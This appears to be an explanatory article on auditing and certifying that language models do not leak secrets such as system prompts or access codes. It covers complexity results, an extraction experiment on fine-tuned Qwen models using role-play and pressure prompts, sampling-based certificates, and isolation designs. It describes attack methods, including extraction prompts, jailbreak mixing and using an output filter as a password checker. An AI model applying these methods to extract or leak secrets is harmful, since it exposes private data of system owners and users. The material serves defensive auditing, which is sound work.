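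An auditor can easily check a leak that someone has already found by running the model on the prompt and passing the response to the judge. Whether any prompt leaks is therefore a question in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The question is also NP-complete, so a fast general method for answering it could be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly.

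A certificate claims that no prompt leaks. Deciding whether this is true is a problem in co-NP, the class where every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here that evidence is one leaking prompt, but there may be no comparably short evidence for a "yes" answer. Feng and Stiller prove that certification is co-NP-complete for greedy decoding, so if every safe model had a short, quickly checkable proof of safety, NP would equal co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

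For any logical formula with, say, 100 true-or-false variables, the proof constructs a model that reads its prompt as a list of 100 values. The model prints the secret if those values make the formula true, and a harmless reply otherwise. A leaking prompt exists exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true, so anyone who could certify every such model that never leaks could also recognise every formula that is never true.

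Sampling makes exact certification harder, because the claim becomes that no prompt leaks with probability above some threshold τ. To check even one prompt exactly, the auditor may have to count how many of the possible random choices lead to a leak. The class PP contains problems of this kind, which ask whether more than half of all random choices give a "yes". Certification requires such a count for every prompt, and Feng and Stiller prove that certification is complete for the corresponding class, co-NP^PP, when τ is any fixed fraction between 0 and 1. A threshold of exactly zero is easier because a single leaking run refutes the claim, so no counting is necessary. Counting is also unnecessary if all the randomness is in one final draw from a table of probabilities that the auditor can compute, as in the yes-or-no model.

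Much of the extra difficulty comes from probabilities extremely close to the threshold. Suppose the auditor can assume that either some prompt leaks with probability above τ + g, or every prompt stays below τ − g. The auditor can then check any suspicious prompt by sampling, but still has to find it. Feng and Stiller's method needs about 1/g² responses to check a prompt, or a million for g = 0.001.

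These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every model (unless the classes turn out to be equal), but they don't show that any particular chatbot is hard to certify. Feng and Stiller prove that one transformer with fixed weights is enough for co-NP-completeness, with only the prompts and length limits varying. However, that transformer is idealised, and they designed it to carry out logical checks.

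### Models simple enough to certify

An auditor can sometimes cover every prompt without trying them all. In a transformer, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from the tokens in the text. Feng and Stiller consider a model with a single attention head, a prompt x made of binary tokens, and only two possible answers. It gives the leaking answer if

β + A(x)/B(x) > 0,

where β is a constant, and A(x) and B(x) are sums with one term for each token. B(x) is always positive, so multiplying by it gives an equivalent condition:

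A(x) + β · B(x) > 0.

The left side is now a single sum over the tokens. The auditor finds its largest value over all prompts by picking the token with the larger term at each position. For 100 positions, 100 comparisons are enough to cover all 2¹⁰⁰ prompts. If the largest value is zero or less, no prompt leaks.

The method still works if earlier layers combine information from neighbouring tokens, as long as each term depends on only a short window of the text. The auditor then has to consider every sequence of tokens the window could contain. Feng and Stiller prove that this is fast if the vocabulary is fixed and the window grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a three-token window has 125 trillion possible sequences.

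Adding a second head to the single layer makes exact certification co-NP-complete, because multiplying by one denominator no longer leaves a simple sum. Those hard cases can depend on extremely small numerical differences. With two layers that each have one head and can attend to the whole prompt, exact certification is co-NP-complete even without such small differences. The first layer can compute summaries that depend on tokens far apart in the prompt, and the second combines them, so the auditor can no longer choose each token separately. Commercial language models have dozens of layers with many heads each, so the fast method doesn't apply to them.

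### What a limited audit misses

Feng and Stiller also measured what an audit misses when it tries only some of the prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on invented 16-character access codes and trained them to refuse requests for the codes. They used two models, three levels of refusal training and eight codes, for a total of 48 pairs of a code and a trained model. For each code they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features: the role-play framing, the request, the answer format and the pressure on the model. They ran every prompt with greedy decoding.

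In 30 of the 48 pairs, at least one prompt made the model print the code. An auditor who tried 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would be expected to miss every leaking prompt in 41% of those pairs. Most of the misses come from 13 pairs with seven or fewer leaking prompts. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor needs to try 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it.

Favouring prompts that shared features with those that had already leaked helped less than one might expect. With 256 prompts, this rule found about 28% of a pair's leaking prompts on average, compared with 6% for random choice, but it found no leaks in about 43% of the pairs. The rule has no information about which features matter until it has found a first leak.

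Trying all 4,096 prompts shows which of them leak, but only for one way of running the model. When the researchers processed prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, 31 pairs leaked instead of 30. The extra pair leaked on a single prompt. Of the 2,658 combinations of pair and prompt that leaked in at least one of the two runs, 13% leaked in only one. Repeating the one-at-a-time run reproduced every output exactly, so the differences weren't random noise. An earlier search with different prompts had also extracted the code from the extra pair, so that pair is "safe" only for these 4,096 prompts, run one at a time.

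The judge in these experiments looks for the complete code, ignoring spaces and punctuation, and also tries decoding parts of the response from base64, a common text encoding. Each of a code's 16 characters is one of 32 letters and digits, so a random code has 80 bits of entropy. A model that always printed the first 15 characters would leak 75 bits and still pass.

A judge of this kind can't detect statistical dependence because it reads one response at a time. Holtzman and West give the example of a report on an unrelated topic in which phrases such as "running out of money" hint at the secret. A judge would have to compare such a report with what the model writes when the secret is different. With greedy decoding and two possible secrets, the auditor can make this comparison by running each prompt once with each secret and counting any difference as a leak. Verifying that no prompt leaks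 is still co-NP-complete, since the logic-puzzle construction works here too.

### Certificates for an average prompt

An auditor who can't try every prompt can instead draw prompts at random from a stated distribution and certify an average. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for this. The auditor writes a program that generates random prompts, for instance by mixing jailbreak instructions (text meant to override a model's safety training) into a request. Lumos runs the program many times, passes the model's responses to a judge and computes a confidence interval for how often the model behaves as required. The prompts must be independent, and the judge can't change or carry over information between runs.

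One test asks a model for people's email addresses. Instead of sampling one response to each prompt, it uses *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a tool that calculates limits on the probability of disclosure from the model's token probabilities. The tool builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A judge checks whether each finished response discloses an address. The total probability of the disclosing responses found so far is the lower limit, and adding the probability of all unfinished responses gives the upper limit. Both limits are certain to hold for that prompt, whenever the search stops.

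Chaudhary and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of ten requests. Averaged over the requests, the 95% interval for the chance of disclosure was 24% to 48% for Qwen-3 4B and 10% to 61% for Llama 3.2 3B. When they sampled one ordinary response per prompt, the interval was 1% to 6% for both models. Single responses drawn from the same distribution would disclose addresses at the same average rate, so sampling alone can't explain the difference. They attribute it to decoding, because the ordinary responses used the models' default settings, while BEAVER calculates probabilities at temperature 1. A certificate for one decoding setting can therefore be badly wrong for another.

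These methods are much better at proving that a model leaks than at proving that it barely leaks. With 50 prompts, the formula that Chaudhary and colleagues use adds a margin of at least 21 percentage points to the upper limit, even if BEAVER computes a zero chance of disclosure for every prompt. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points would take about 10,200 prompts.

BEAVER's upper limit is at least the probability of the unfinished responses, which averaged 22% for one model in a test of toxic language with responses of up to 32 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "safe" if at least 90% of the response probability is acceptable, so a "safe" prompt may disclose an address one time in ten. They call a prompt "risky" if its disclosure rate is above 10%. They are 95% confident that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their email test are risky for each of five models. Some of those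 disclosures may be guesses, because each prompt shows five addresses from the same domain and a model can often work out the next one from the pattern.

An average over prompts also doesn't account for an attacker who can choose the prompt. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 always reveals the secret and the others never do. The average disclosure rate is 0.05%, and a test of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts would find no leaks 22% of the time. In that case, the auditor could use the rule of three to truthfully certify an average rate below 0.1%, but an attacker who knew the right prompt would succeed every time.

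### Keeping the secret away from the model

The simplest guarantee is to leave the secret out of everything the model reads. If nothing else in the context depends on the secret, the leakage is zero for every prompt, decoder and number of questions, so no estimate is needed.

*TRAP* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work with private documents, argues that instructions in a prompt can never reduce the probability of leakage to zero. It tests a method that replaces each private value, such as a buyer's tax number, with a labeled placeholder and stores the real value in a table that the model can't read. This eliminated leakage when the software was given the exact parts of the document to mask, but worked less well when it had to find them in an image by text recognition. Even with perfect masking, the placeholder reveals that the document contains a tax number, so the guarantee covers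 only the number's value.

*A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (2026) applies the same idea to data analysis. An outside company's model writes the analysis program from a description of the data. The program runs on the analyst's system, and the model never receives the records, the results or the error messages. But the paper acknowledges that this doesn't achieve noninterference over a whole project, because the analyst reads the results and then asks for more work. If a hospital analyst runs a report on infections and then asks for a breakdown of one ward, the model's provider can guess what the report showed.

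A filter can also give a guarantee by construction, but a weaker one. Feng and Stiller describe a filter that replaces every response the judge flags with a fixed safe reply, so no response counts as a leak under that judge. But the filter's decisions can still reveal the secret, as with the email assistant's word limit. For example, an attacker can have the model repeat candidate codes and use the filter as a password checker.

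Isolation works for credentials and records that the model can handle without reading, but not for most system prompts, because their purpose is to influence what the model writes.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an online shop lets customers pick from a menu of 20 questions, and the software allows the model to answer only "yes" or "no". The system prompt has two versions, identical except that one says prices will rise in January and the other says they will stay the same. The secret is which version is in use. The shop wants to promise that a customer who thinks both versions are equally likely can't guess the right one more than 51% of the time after seeing one answer.

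The auditor runs the deployed model at temperature 1 on the deployed software and hardware, starts a new conversation for each question and mixes the two versions in random order. Since the answer is a single word, no decoder can have a larger advantage than the gap between the two versions' rates of "yes". The auditor can therefore count answers instead of testing individual decoders, and the promise holds if the gap is at most 0.02 for every question.

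To be 95% confident about all 20 gaps together, the auditor needs 99.75% confidence in each, so each interval extends 3.02 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. With 50,000 one-word answers per version for each question, or two million in all, the standard error is at most √(0.5/50,000), or 0.0032, and the interval extends 0.0096 either way. Any observed gap up to 0.0104 then supports the promise. A model with no leak would pass on all 20 questions about 98% of the time.

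Suppose the largest gap is for a question about gift wrapping, with 26,210 yeses under one version and 25,910 under the other. The gap is 0.006, or 1.9 standard errors, which is below the 3.02 required by the zero-leakage test, so the auditor hasn't found a leak. If there were no leak, at least one of the 20 questions would still show a gap this large about 70% of the time.

The upper confidence bound on the gap is 0.006 + 0.0096 = 0.0156. For a customer who starts with even odds, the chance of a right guess is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.0156/2, or 50.8%. Maximal leakage is at most log₂(1.0156), or 0.022 bits, whatever the customer believed beforehand. The auditor can write:

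> A customer starts with even odds on which of the two system prompts is in use, asks one of the 20 menu questions once in a fresh conversation, and sees only the answer. With 95% confidence, the customer's chance of guessing the prompt correctly is at most 50.8%, whichever question they ask. This applies to the tested model, software and hardware at temperature 1.

The auditor can't write that the chatbot doesn't leak, or that customers may ask as many questions as they like. For several answers, the advantage is at most the sum of the single-answer limits, so the result guarantees that a customer's chance of being right is at most 54.7% after six answers. If the true gap were equal to the upper bound, a customer who asked the gift-wrapping question 1,000 times could be right about 69% of the time. To keep that chance below 55% after 1,000 questions, the gap would have to be at most about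 0.0040, and an audit would need about 50 million answers to confirm this.

If the chatbot wrote free text, counting would no longer cover every decoder, but an auditor who can read output probabilities could score each response under both versions. For a response y, the score is

|p(y|1) − p(y|0)| / (p(y|1) + p(y|0)),

which is 0 if both versions are equally likely to produce the response and 1 if only one of them can. With half of the responses drawn from each version, the average score is the advantage of the best possible decoder. Scores always lie between 0 and 1, so the formula from the email test gives an upper limit on their average. With 5,000 responses per question, an average score of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.010, the limit is about 0.014. That takes 100,000 responses in total, a twentieth of the number needed for counting one-word answers. But even if none of the 5,000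 responses stated the pricing plan, the model could still state it in about one response in 800.

If customers could also type their own questions, the auditor would have to draw test questions from a stated distribution. The certificate would then bound only the average leak over that distribution, and a customer who found an unusually revealing question could learn much more than the average.
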